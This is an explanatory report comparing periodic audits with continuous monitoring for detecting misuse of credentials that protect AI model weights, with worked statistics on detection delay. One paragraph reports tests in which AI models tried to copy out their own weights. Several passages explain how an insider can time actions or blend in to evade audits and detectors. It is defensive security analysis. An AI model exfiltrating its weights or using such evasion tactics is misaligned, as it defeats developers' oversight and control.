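# Detecting misuse of access credentials to AI model weights: periodic audits and continuous monitoring compared

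## Which credentials give access to model weights, and what counts as detecting their misuse?

Model weights are the numbers that training produces in an AI system. A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists of a design, called its architecture, and a very long list of these numbers. Anyone who has both can run the model on their own computers, without the limits its developer placed on it. Developers of the most capable models therefore protect the weights with locks, passwords and encryption, and give certain people and programs credentials to get past them. A credential is anything that grants access, including physical keys and cryptographic keys.

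People lose credentials, thieves steal or copy them, and rightful holders occasionally use them for purposes the owner never authorised. A defender has broadly two ways to detect such misuse. A periodic audit checks at intervals that keys, accounts, permissions and copies of the weights match the record. Continuous monitoring records each use of a credential and examines the records as they arrive. Which method finds misuse sooner depends a good deal on the kind of misuse, because some kinds leave traces that an auditor can find, some leave traces only in logs, and some leave almost none.

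### Where the weights sit

Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed about thirty experts on the theft of weights. A thief avoids that expense but must still pay to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and might be inferred from them.

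The weights are a set of files, terabytes in size for the largest models, and a company needs several copies to operate. RAND considered five environments that need protection: the training cluster; the research environment, where staff adjust and test the model; internal deployment; the servers that handle customers' requests; and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. In on-premises deployment, some of the credentials that protect the weights belong to the other organisation's employees.

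Credentials can also give access to unplanned copies of the weights. Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages. Backups accumulate, and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it. RAND treats such extra copies as a separate route of attack and gives precedents from outside AI. Attackers accessed backups of user databases that Uber kept in a less secure environment. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. The controls around the main copy of the weights don't protect a stray copy, so the credential that matters is whichever one guards the laptop or test server holding it.

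A company also cannot recall a copied file. Revoking the credential used to copy the weights prevents further use of that credential but does not affect the copy, which is complete, runs without any contact with the company, and can itself be copied. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A defender who catches the misuse of a credential before the copying finishes may therefore save the weights, while catching it afterwards still allows the defender to fix the security gap and warn others, which is useful but much less so.

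### Keys, badges, passwords and tokens

The first credentials on the path to the weights are physical, since the weights sit on machines in a building. Control PE-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers physical entry. As reproduced by STIGViewer, it lists keys, locks, combinations, biometric readers and card readers as access devices. In a data centre, the credentials would be a badge for the building, a key or badge for the server room, and perhaps the combination to a safe holding backup media.

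A hardware security key belongs partly to this group. It is a small device that a person connects to a computer to prove their identity at login, so it can go missing like any other key, but it gives access to digital systems. At the second of its five security levels, RAND recommends one for anyone who interacts with the weights, with a new check for each interaction or after a short period, such as 60 seconds, since the last check.

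The same people often hold both kinds. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, describes who has what access in an organisation that manages cryptographic keys. The system administrator has the key to the secure server rooms and access to administration keys and secrets. Physical security staff have universal access to the building and "break glass" access to the safes, meaning emergency access outside the normal procedure. A "crypto custodian" opens the safes that contain cryptographic material and also audits them. Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may have break-glass access to all the relevant encryption keys. This particularly concerned RAND because such access bypasses many other defences and some of these departments know little about technology.

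The digital credentials are more various:

- A password, usually with a second factor such as the hardware key, identifies a person at login.
- A session token is a string that a server issues after login and that stands in for the password until it expires. Whoever copies it can often skip the login.
- A service account is an account for a program, with a password or key of its own.
- An API key is a string that one program presents to another to gain access. A customer's API key normally lets its holder put questions to the model, which is a long way from possessing it. An internal API key for the storage system may open the weights themselves.
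- An encryption key turns the stored weights back into usable form.

RAND recommends 256-bit encryption for stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated key management system. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, while the weights it encrypts take up terabytes. Many experts doubt that anyone could leak a whole model through a side channel (a physical by-product of computing, such as power consumption or sound) because information flows too slowly, but a key is small enough to leak that way.

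Programs hold many of these credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate says that secrets such as API keys typically provide machine-to-machine access. An inference server (one that runs the finished model) must read the weights, a training job must write them, and a backup process must copy them, all at hours when no employee is present. Detecting misuse of these credentials therefore can't depend on employees noticing unexpected logins to their own accounts.

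AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions by itself, are a newer class of credential holder. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that a model with authorised access to an organisation's systems is an insider and needs the same scrutiny as a human one. They rely on a US government definition under which an insider may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so their argument also covers a model that does harm by mistake while using a valid credential. They also cite research in which models tried to copy out their own weights, though they acknowledge that this happened in controlled, adversarial tests. Their memorandum is about government agencies and contractors, but an agent that runs experiments on a developer's research cluster needs credentials for much the same reasons as an employee who works on that cluster.

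Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The programs that have access are in addition to these people.

### Loss, copying, outside use and abuse

When a security team reports a "compromised" credential, it may mean any of four events.

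Loss is the simplest case, where a key, badge or hardware key is no longer where it should be. Passwords and tokens are rarely lost this way, because a thief copies them and leaves the originals in place.

Physical credentials can be copied as well as digital ones. RAND cites researchers at the security company F-Secure who exploited a flaw in a digital lock system to copy hotel master keys. Copying a password can take no skill. In a survey RAND cites, 57 percent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes, which anyone walking past can read. Attackers can also forge new credentials. In the attack on Microsoft's Outlook email known as Storm-0558, the intruders obtained a cryptographic key and used it to make authentication tokens, which let them into the accounts of dozens of organisations. An inventory of properly issued tokens would not have revealed the forged ones.

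Use by an outsider occurs when someone not entitled to a credential presents it, whether it was stolen, copied or forged. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, which RAND also describes, the attackers recorded an employee's keystrokes on a personal computer and then used the password to reach sensitive company material. They copied and used the password at different times and on different machines, only one of which the company could routinely log.

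The rightful holder of a credential can misuse it without any theft. Terry Childs, whom Pistillo and colleagues list as a human precedent, was the principal network engineer for the city of San Francisco and had legitimate administrative access to its fibre-optic network. He used that access to deny others control over parts of the network.

The table compares the two kinds of evidence for each of these events. Its entries are inferences from what an inventory and a log contain, and a real case may span several rows.

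| Event | Gap in an inventory? | Trace in a log? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a key, badge or hardware key | Yes | No, until someone tries to use it |
| Copying of a credential | No | Usually not, unless the copier read it from a system that logs reads |
| Use by an outsider | Only if the outsider took the original | Yes, if the door or server keeps a log |
| Abuse by the rightful holder | No | Yes, but the entry looks like ordinary work |

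A thief who steals a badge and swipes it at the server room leaves two signs of misuse, the missing badge and the record of the swipe. Someone who copies a metal key and opens an ordinary mechanical lock leaves neither, so the defender has to rely on a camera or a guard to detect the entry.

The traces in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look. The log that RAND expects even at its lowest security level shows which account accessed the weights and when, but not who was using the account. An outsider with a copied password appears in the log as the employee. When someone abuses their own access, the log has the right name, but no log directly records that their purpose was wrong. Somebody has to infer that from the hour, the volume of data, or the engineer's lack of any reason to open that file.

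The inventory can do more than its column suggests, however, because an auditor also finds things that should not exist, such as an account nobody requested, a permission left in place after its project ended, or a copy of the weights on the wrong server. RAND advises companies that cannot prevent unauthorised copies to search their networks for them regularly. If an intruder created an account, or stored a copy somewhere while extracting the weights, that account or copy may be the most durable evidence available.

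Misuse counts as detected only when the defender recognises from this evidence that it is misuse, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the misuse to that point. A key missing at the annual count is a reason to change the lock, but it may have been misplaced rather than stolen. If a log entry records the theft of the weights but no person or program has picked it out, the theft is still undetected.

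### How continuous is "continuous"?

Key inventories are an example of a periodic audit. Control PE-3, in the copy at myctrl.tools, requires an organisation to keep logs of physical access, count its access devices at a frequency it chooses, and change keys when one is lost or a holder leaves. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *PE-3 Physical Access Control* sets that frequency at once a year. If a key goes missing the week after a count and its holder doesn't report it, the next count is almost twelve months away.

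Continuous monitoring can be done at intervals. *Information Security Continuous Monitoring (ISCM) for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST Special Publication 800-137; Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011), the main American text on the subject, defines it as "maintaining ongoing awareness of information security, vulnerabilities, and threats" to support decisions about risk. A note explains that "continuous" and "ongoing" mean assessment "at a frequency sufficient to support risk-based security decisions", which does not require monitoring without pause. When NIST (2011) announced the publication, it highlighted a list of criteria for deciding how often to check each control, and the frequency may differ between controls.

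By that definition, an organisation that counts its server-room keys every month is monitoring them continuously, provided it had good grounds for deciding that a monthly count is frequent enough. The definition is reasonable for overseeing a whole set of safeguards, most of which change slowly, but it is less useful for comparing how fast two methods catch a thief. For credentials, the narrower sense is better, in which the defender records each use and examines the record as it arrives, using rules, statistics or human review.

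Even in the narrower sense, auditing and monitoring lie on a scale, and it is hard to say where one ends and the other begins. Under RAND's third security level, guards sweep the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month and for intruders about once an hour. Both sweeps are periodic, but the hourly one is closer to continuous monitoring. A daily reading of the access log falls between them, and an automatic rule that raises an alarm seconds after an odd login is closer still to continuous.

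Even frequent counts of keys can miss what happens between them, which a log would record. If someone borrows a key for twenty minutes and returns it before the next hourly count, no key will be missing at the count, but an electronic lock would have recorded the door opening.

Access logs help only when someone reviews them. According to STIGViewer, PE-3 allows these logs to be "procedural, automated, or some combination thereof", so a paper sign-in sheet at the server-room door can qualify. A company that logs every use of every credential but reads the logs only at a quarterly review is in effect running a periodic audit. The logs give it better evidence than a key count would, but an entry from the second day of the quarter still goes unread for nearly three months. The Australian Signals Directorate says that monitoring alerts should trigger a response, such as revoking or replacing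 the key.

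## How is detection delay measured?

Few published figures measure detection delay exactly from the start of misuse to its recognition. Security companies use different start and end points, sometimes for metrics with the same name, and they can only count the cases that somebody found.

### From theft to containment

Misuse of a stolen credential usually involves six events. A thief obtains the credential, and someone later uses it. A system records part of that use, and a rule flags the record. A person then recognises the flagged activity as misuse, and the defender contains it by revoking the credential and removing the intruder.

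Some cases lack one of the events used to measure delay. A rightful holder can abuse a badge without any theft, and an auditor can find a badge missing without an automatic alert. Suppose the auditor notices the missing badge on Wednesday and cancels it, and the thief first tries a door on Friday. No misuse succeeds, so a measure that starts at the first misuse doesn't count the audit's detection.

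The intervals vary as well. Some criminal groups break into networks and pass the access to other groups. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers break-ins that Google's incident-response business investigated, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

In the following invented case, a thief takes model weights from an AI developer.

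| Day | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Compromise | A thief copies an access key from an engineer's laptop |
| 20 | First misuse | The thief uses the key to enter the research cluster through a server that keeps no logs |
| 25 | First trace | The thief lists the files in the weight store, which logs every request |
| 40 | Alert | The thief starts copying the weights, and four minutes later a rule flags the volume of data |
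| 43 | Recognition | An analyst opens the alert and realises that the engineer did not make the request |
| 45 | Containment | The company revokes the key and shuts the thief out |

SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present before detection. SecurView's *Breach Dwell Time*, a security company's glossary entry, ends dwell time at containment instead. Rapid7, another security company, defines mean time to detect as the average time from the start of a threat to its detection. It defines mean time to respond (MTTR) as covering the period after detection, until the problem is fixed. Both means are averages over many incidents and require one number for each, but a single incident could have several possible numbers.

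| Measure | Starts | Stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | First misuse | Recognition | 23 days |
| Dwell time (SecurityWeek) | Intruder enters the network | Alert or recognition | 20 or 23 days |
| Dwell time (SecurView) | Theft of the key, or entry into the network | Containment | 45 or 25 days |
| Time to detect (Rapid7) | Theft of the key, or first misuse | Alert or recognition | 20 to 43 days |
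| Time to detect, from the logs alone | First trace | Alert | 15 days |
| Time to respond | Alert or recognition | Containment | 5 or 2 days |
| Speed of the alerting rule | Start of copying | Alert | 4 minutes |

The results range from four minutes to 45 days, all calculated correctly. Much of the difference comes from the three days when the alert sat unread. Rapid7 warns that such backlogs can lengthen detection time even when the signals appear early, and that a team needs to agree on which moment counts as detection. A company that ends its time to detect at the alert and starts its time to respond at recognition leaves out the three days. It would report 20 days plus 2, though the intruder had 25 days in the network. If the copying took nine hours, the weights were gone long before the analyst opened the alert, however fast the rule was.

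Detection delay depends on the event it is measured from. In an example from Danielson (2026), *How to Reduce Dwell Time in Cybersecurity Before Ransomware Deploys*, a program begins stealing login credentials at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, and security tools catch it at noon on Monday. The company then discovers that the attacker broke in three months earlier. The delay is 57 hours if measured from the start of the credential theft and three months if measured from the break-in. The first figure is more useful for assessing a rule that looks for credential theft, while the second is a better guide to how much the attacker could have done.

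### What a median of 14 days describes

Mandiant put the global median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before detection, at 14 days in its 2025 cases, up from 11 in 2024. SecurityWeek gives earlier medians of 146 days in 2015 and 10 days in 2023. The 2025 median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) describes these workers as people whom the North Korean state deploys as remote contractors under false identities to raise money.

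Dwell time is an awkward measure for insiders such as these contractors. Their employer gives them valid credentials, and because they obtained the job by fraud, it makes some sense to count from their first login. But for an engineer who works honestly for five years and then starts stealing, counting from first access would give a dwell time of five years even if the misuse began yesterday.

Mandiant attributes the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the groups it observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. This larger share of intruders who wanted to stay hidden is enough to raise the median, even if defenders became no slower at catching any particular kind of intruder.

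Mandiant's cases are also not a random sample of intrusions. They come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), and an organisation generally hires investigators after it has learned of something serious. If its own staff block a stolen password within ten minutes, it probably won't call anyone. Leaving out such cases makes the median too high, but the data also omit intrusions that nobody has found, which pulls it down. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

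Investigators also have to reconstruct the start date from surviving evidence, and missing evidence mostly makes the measured delay too short. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average in Mandiant's cases, but a standard policy keeps logs for only 90 days. An investigator who dates such an intrusion from the oldest surviving log entry will record about three months instead of thirteen. Other evidence can show an earlier start, but Mandiant has also seen intruders clear logs and disguise their changes to files.

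IBM's 2026 survey found a mean of 183 days to identify a breach, far above Mandiant's 14, and another 64 days to contain it, as reported in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Part of the gap probably comes from IBM's use of a mean, which a few very long cases can dominate. The samples also differ, since IBM surveyed 602 organisations that had incidents between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston Privacy (2026), whereas Mandiant used its own investigations. The two figures therefore can't show whether detection usually takes two weeks or six months.

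### Intrusions that nobody found

Suppose ten intruders enter a company's network on the same day. Over the next year the company detects seven of them, after 1, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 131 days. The median of these seven delays is 10 days and the mean is 30. The longest delay accounts for more than 60 percent of the total, and without it the mean would be about 13 days.

The other three intruders are still undetected when the year ends, so we know only that each delay is longer than 365 days. Statisticians call such observations censored because the study ended before detection occurred.

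Leaving out the three undetected intrusions makes the company seem much faster at detection than it is. The median delay across all ten intrusions is 30 days, using the usual convention of taking the midpoint between the fifth and sixth delays (20 and 40 days). That is three times the median of the detected cases. The mean is at least 130 days, even if the company finds all three remaining intruders the next day. If it never finds them, the mean has no finite value.

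Better detection can also raise the published median delay. If the company buys better tools and finds the last three intruders on day 400, the median of its detected cases rises from 10 days to 30. Something similar can happen in Mandiant's statistics, which group cases by the year of the investigation. A 393-day intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 began before 2025, while an intruder who broke in that year and is still hidden will be counted in a later edition, if at all. Some of the rise in Mandiant's median might therefore come from better detection of old intrusions, though the published figures aren't enough to determine how much.

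Statisticians have a standard way to use censored cases, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It gives the probability S(t) that a case is still undetected at time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The product has one factor for each delay, up to t, at which the defender detected at least one case. In each factor, n is the number of cases still undetected and under observation just before that delay, and d is the number detected at that delay. For the ten intruders, the first detection gives a factor of 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The second gives 1 − 1/9, and multiplying the two gives 0.8. After the fifth detection, on day 20, S is 0.5.

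With ten cases that all start on the same day, simple counting gives the same answer as the estimator. The estimator becomes useful when cases start at different times. If a company has observed one case for only 14 days, that case counts toward n for those 14 days and then drops out. The company doesn't have to discard it or treat it as a failure to detect an intruder within a year.

The estimator needs a list of the undetected cases, however, and a real company doesn't know which intruders are still in its network. Breach statistics are truncated, meaning they include only detected cases. The company can't recover the missing cases from this data without assumptions about how many there are. It can avoid this problem by staging the misuse itself, since it then knows how many attempts it made. Mandiant recommends such exercises with red teams, who imitate attackers, and advises measuring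 how long the security team takes to detect and respond.

### Detection by a deadline

For model weights, a more useful measure is the probability of detection within a given time, such as an hour or a day. The company in the example caught one intruder in ten within a day, four in ten within ten days and seven in ten within a year. The remaining three in ten count as misses at every deadline up to a year, so nobody has to guess when they will be detected.

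The deadline can also be the time an intruder needs to do harm. Suppose each intruder needed two days to copy the weights. If the company had caught its slowest detected case after 26 days instead of 131, its mean delay for the seven detected cases would have fallen from 30 days to 15, but it would still have caught only one intruder in ten before the copying finished.

The choice of measure can decide which method looks better. Suppose a monitoring rule detects six in ten thefts within an hour and never detects the rest, while an annual audit eventually finds every theft. The audit has the better mean delay, about six months if thefts are spread evenly through the year, because the thefts the rule never detects leave it with no finite mean. But the rule is far more likely to detect a theft within an hour, which is what matters to a company hoping to interrupt the copying of its weights.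 A company that wants to know whether someone took the weights at all would look at the chance of detection within a longer deadline, so it makes sense to report results for several deadlines.

Mandiant's median can be read as one point on such a scale, with half of the detected intruders found within 14 days. It doesn't show how many of them the victims caught in the first hour.

### Who noticed first

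In 2025, organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's cases, up from 43 percent the year before. An outside body told them in 34 percent, and the attacker told them in 14 percent.

Attackers who announce themselves are often ransomware groups, which disable a victim's systems and demand payment. The attacker was the first to notify the victim in 44 percent of ransomware cases. Kutscher's 2025 summary gave a median dwell time of 5 days for cases that attackers announced in 2024, compared with 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion and 26 when an outside party reported it. Cases announced by attackers lower the overall median even though the victim's defences didn't detect the intrusion.

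Ransomware accounts for less than half of the 14 percent of cases that attackers announced. It made up 13 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, and attackers announced 44 percent of those, or about 6 percent of all cases. The rest may have included cases where thieves threatened to publish stolen data. Someone who steals model weights to extort money would also have a reason to announce the theft, but a government that wants to run the model would not. For that kind of thief, the 122-day median for espionage is a closer guide than the 14-day figure, though it excludes spying that nobody has detected.

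Mandiant's executive edition for 2026 doesn't break down the median delay by source of detection. Help Net Security reports 2025 medians of about 9 days for internal detection and 25 days for external notification, and describes the second figure as a rise from 11 days. That comparison looks like a mistake, because 11 days was the 2024 median for all cases, and Kutscher gave 26 days for external notification that year. On those numbers, the internal and external medians each fell by about a day while the overall median rose by three. This is possible because the overall median also depends on how delays are spread within each group and on the cases announced by attackers.

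An outside body can give the first notice only if the victim's staff haven't already found the intrusion, so the cases that staff find hard to detect tend to end up in the external group. The 16-day difference therefore doesn't show that internal detection saves 16 days. A comparison of audits and monitoring would have the same problem if it used only the cases each had found, as would fraud surveys that give median durations by detection method.

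Mandiant's figures also cover many intrusions that don't start with stolen credentials. SecurityWeek reports that attackers got in with stolen credentials in 9 percent of the 2025 cases and by exploiting software flaws in 32 percent. Attackers who enter through a flaw may still use credentials later, and Mandiant found that attackers who stay for over a year often prefer legitimate credentials to custom malware. The median for credential misuse alone could well be longer than 14 days.

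Finally, the 52 percent combines all the ways an organisation can find an intruder itself, including automatic alerts and an auditor's discovery of an account that nobody requested. The executive edition doesn't separate these methods, so neither the 52 percent nor the 14-day median can show whether audits or continuous monitoring found intruders sooner.

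## How soon can each method detect misuse in principle?

How soon an audit detects misuse depends on how often and how reliably the auditor checks. For continuous monitoring, the delay depends on how much credential use the logs cover, how likely a rule is to flag misuse, and how quickly someone reads the alert. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. An intruder who has stolen an administrator's password uses it once, to create a new account on an AI developer's research cluster, and plans to return through that account later. A log may record the account's creation. The account also stays on the system, so an auditor who compares the accounts with the approved list can find it.

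### Waiting for the next audit

Suppose the auditor checks the accounts every T days and has probability p of noticing an improper one at each check, regardless of the results of earlier checks. Assume also that the intruder starts at a random point between two checks and that the account stays until someone finds it.

The next check is then T/2 days away on average. The auditor needs 1/p checks on average to notice the account, which means 1/p − 1 further intervals after the first check. The mean delay is therefore

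T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

For a monthly audit with T = 30 days and p = 0.9, this comes to 18.3 days. The wait for the first check accounts for 15 days, and the chance that the auditor overlooks the account adds the other 3.3. Checking twice as often would halve the delay, while making each check perfect would shorten it by only 3.3 days.

The assumption about repeated checks is optimistic. An auditor who overlooks an account because its name looks like that of a real backup program will probably overlook it next month too. In the extreme case, the auditor recognises nine in ten improper accounts at the first check and never recognises the rest, so the mean delay is infinite.

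An intruder who knows the schedule can create the account just after a check and have almost 30 days before the next one. This raises the mean detection delay from 18.3 days, the figure for an intruder who starts at a random time, to T/p, or 33.3 days.

Audits are also likely to miss misuse when the evidence doesn't last. If an employee borrows a colleague's badge for two days and then returns it, a monthly count has a 2/30 chance, or 6.7 percent, of falling within those two days. If the auditor then notices the missing badge with probability p = 0.9, the overall chance of detection is 6 percent. No later count can find the badge missing, so the formula for the mean delay doesn't apply. A borrower who knows the date of the count can avoid it.

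### Waiting for an alert

For monitoring, let the coverage c be the share of possible uses that leave a record the defender examines. Let q be the probability that a rule raises an alert on recorded misuse, and L the time between the misuse and a person recognising it. If the intruder does only one thing that a log could record, the defender detects it with probability c × q, after a delay of L.

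With c = 0.95 and q = 0.6, monitoring detects 57 percent of intruders. It misses 5 percent because they leave no record that the defender examines, and 38 percent because no rule flags the record they leave.

An intruder who keeps using the credential gives the rules more chances. If each event has a fresh probability q of raising an alert, and the intruder's route into the system is either logged throughout or not at all, the chance of an alert within n events is

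c × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

If continuous monitoring flags each misuse event with probability q = 0.6, the chance that it has detected an intruder after three events is 89 percent. This chance can never exceed 95 percent because some access routes have no logs. For intruders on logged routes, the mean delay between the first event and detection is D(1/q − 1) + L, where D is the time between events and L is the review lag. With one event a day and a review lag of four hours, the mean delay is 20 hours.

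This formula resembles the one for audits because the intruder's actions take the place of the auditor's checks. But the intruder decides how often to act. An account that nobody uses for two months generates no events for a rule to flag, whereas an auditor can see it on the list of accounts as easily as a busy one. The formula is also optimistic in assuming that each event gives an independent chance of detection, since a rule that misses one kind of request will probably miss it again.

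Delays in reviewing alerts can cancel most of the advantage of continuous monitoring. If staff check alerts once a week, and an alert comes at a random time in the week, the chance that they recognise the misuse within six hours falls from 57 percent to 2 percent.

### The two methods by deadline

The probability that a monthly audit has found the account by day t is p × t/T, for t up to 30. The table compares this probability with the one for monitoring.

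| Time since the intruder created the account | Monitoring | Monthly audit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 57% | 0.75% | 57% |
| 1 day | 57% | 3% | 58% |
| 7 days | 57% | 21% | 66% |
| 19 days | 57% | 57% | 82% |
| 30 days | 57% | 90% | 96% |
| 60 days | 57% | 99% | 99.6% |

These figures rest on the following assumptions:

- The intruder starts at a random point in the audit cycle and causes one event that a log could record.
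- Staff review each alert in less than six hours and recognise the misuse when they see it.
- Nobody goes back to search old logs for events that raised no alert.
- The account stays in place, and each monthly check has a fresh 90 percent chance of finding it.
- The intruders whom monitoring misses are no harder for the auditor to find than the others.

For the first few days, monitoring is much more likely to have detected the misuse. The audit catches up on day 19 and then overtakes it, because an auditor can still find the account long after the single event that monitoring could have caught. To match monitoring at the six-hour deadline, the auditor would have to check about every nine and a half hours, far more often than a periodic audit normally would.

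The last assumption matters most for the combined figures. If an account with a convincing name gets past both the rule and the auditor, the two methods tend to miss the same intruders. In the worst case, the combined figure at day 30 would be 90 percent, no better than the audit alone.

The example also favours the audit because the intruder creates an account, which an audit can find. If the intruder had only copied a password and read some files, the whole audit column would be zero. The monitoring figures likewise assume that the intruder entered through a server that keeps logs, and would be zero otherwise. The time a thief needs to copy the weights determines which row of the table matters.

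### False alarms

A company could raise q by flagging more events, but most of the extra alerts would be false. Suppose its systems record a million events a day and a rule wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the legitimate ones. That gives 1,000 false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 83 hours, more than ten analysts can work in eight-hour shifts.

Misuse is so rare that nearly every alert is false, even with a fairly accurate rule. Let b be the share of events that are misuse and f the false alarm rate. Bayes' theorem gives the share of alerts that are genuine:

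bq / (bq + (1 − b)f)

With one event of misuse among the million, q = 0.6 and f = 0.001, about one alert in 1,700 (0.06 percent) is genuine. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the rule could wrongly flag only about one legitimate event in 1.7 million.

People tend to overlook how much the rarity of misuse affects detection, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, because intrusions are rare, the false alarm rate limits a detection system's performance, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions. The rates that real systems achieve have to be measured, but the base-rate arithmetic applies to all of them.

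Tightening the rule can also make it miss more misuse. If the team cuts the alerts to 100 a day and q falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as a result, the chance of detecting the new account drops from 57 to 38 percent. False alarms are less of a problem for an audit because it examines far fewer things. An auditor who compares 2,000 accounts a month with the approved list and wrongly questions 0.1 percent of them has two accounts to clear up.

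*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring alerts makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. Waiting can help because several weak signs from one account may together be strong evidence, but it also delays the response. Statisticians have worked out quite precisely how much time a detector needs for a given rate of false alarms.

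### Adding up weak evidence

The field of quickest change detection deals with a series of observations whose statistical pattern changes at an unknown moment, such as when an intruder takes over an account. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the field to quality control in factories. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits, much as a simple alerting rule checks each event on its own. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum (CUSUM) method, which also adds up the evidence from past measurements and so detects small changes faster.

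Suppose a backup program has an account that normally requests some unfamiliar file in one hour out of ten. An intruder who explores the system through that account does so in half of all hours. The CUSUM detector then works as follows:

1. For each hour, it divides the probability of what happened under misuse by its probability under normal use, and takes the natural logarithm. An hour with an unfamiliar request scores ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. A quiet hour scores ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.59.
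2. It adds the score to a running total W. If the result is below zero, it sets W to zero.
3. It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

In symbols, with x for what happened in the latest hour, f₀ for the probabilities under normal use and f₁ for those under misuse:

W(new) = max(0, W(old) + ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)))

The total starts at zero. An hour with an unfamiliar request raises it to 1.61, an hour without one then lowers it to 1.02, and two more hours with such requests raise it to 4.24. Under normal use, nine hours in ten have no unfamiliar requests, so the total keeps falling back to zero. Under misuse, it rises by about half a point an hour on average. Because the total can't fall below zero, months of innocent use don't lower it so far that later misuse takes longer to detect.

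The threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept. Let γ be the target average number of observations before a false alarm, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) and others call the average run length to false alarm. Setting the threshold b to ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ. If the company accepts one false alarm a year from this account, γ is 8,760 hourly observations and b is 9.08. Six consecutive hours with unfamiliar requests would reach that threshold.

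In 1971, the statistician Gary Lorden developed the first theory of how fast any such detector can be in the worst case, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of his work, recounts. When γ is large, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(f₁‖f₀), measures how different misuse looks from normal use. It equals the average score per observation during misuse, which in the example is 0.5 × 1.61 + 0.5 × (−0.59) = 0.51. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language model errors, explains the formula intuitively: the false alarm limit requires ln γ units of evidence, and each observation supplies D units on average.

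Detecting misuse of the account in the example therefore takes about 9.08/0.51 = 17.8 hours. Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and George Moustakides later proved that no detector has a smaller worst-case average delay for the same false alarm rate. Both results assume that observations are independent and that the designer knows f₀ and f₁.

Because the delay grows with the logarithm of γ, reducing false alarms adds little delay. Going from one false alarm a month to one a year lengthens the delay only from about 13 hours to 18. If the company watches 10,000 such accounts and wants one false alarm a year from all of them together, γ must be 10,000 times larger for each account, but the delay only doubles, to about 36 hours.

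The divergence, D, has a much stronger effect on the delay. If an intruder requests unfamiliar files in 20 percent of hours, against the normal 10 percent, D is 0.044 and the delay is 204 hours, or eight and a half days, even if the detector is designed for exactly that behaviour. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that faint changes in markets also take a long time to detect. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a related detector took about 500 observations to find a shift in the average that was too small to see on a plot.

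If an engineer steals the weights through requests identical to their ordinary work, D = 0, and the theft cannot be detected from those observations, however many are collected. This detector also needs at least six observations, so a thief who finishes in one or two hours leaves too few. Adding up evidence works best against intruders who stay and explore. Detecting a single huge transfer requires a rule that can act on one event.

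In practice, defenders rarely know what misuse will look like. Lorden also proposed a version that tries a range of possible patterns and uses whichever best fits the recent observations. It reaches the same limiting delay for patterns within that range, but it has to store past observations and do more computation.

Veeravalli and Banerjee cite a result by Moustakides that Lorden's worst-case measure of delay corresponds to an adversary who sees the observations and picks the worst moment to start, much like an insider who can read the logs. For CUSUM, the worst moment is when the total is at zero. The 17.8-hour figure already assumes that starting point, but it doesn't account for an insider who stops whenever the total gets high and resumes after a few quiet hours have lowered it. The total should therefore be kept secret from the people whose accounts it covers.

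### Checks that an insider can't predict

Game theorists have studied the same contest for audits as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources tries to verify that someone obeys a rule, and the other side chooses when to break it. Avenhaus and Krieger developed the models in *Inspection Games over Time* (2020) partly for the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections are meant to deter countries from diverting nuclear material "by the risk of early detection".

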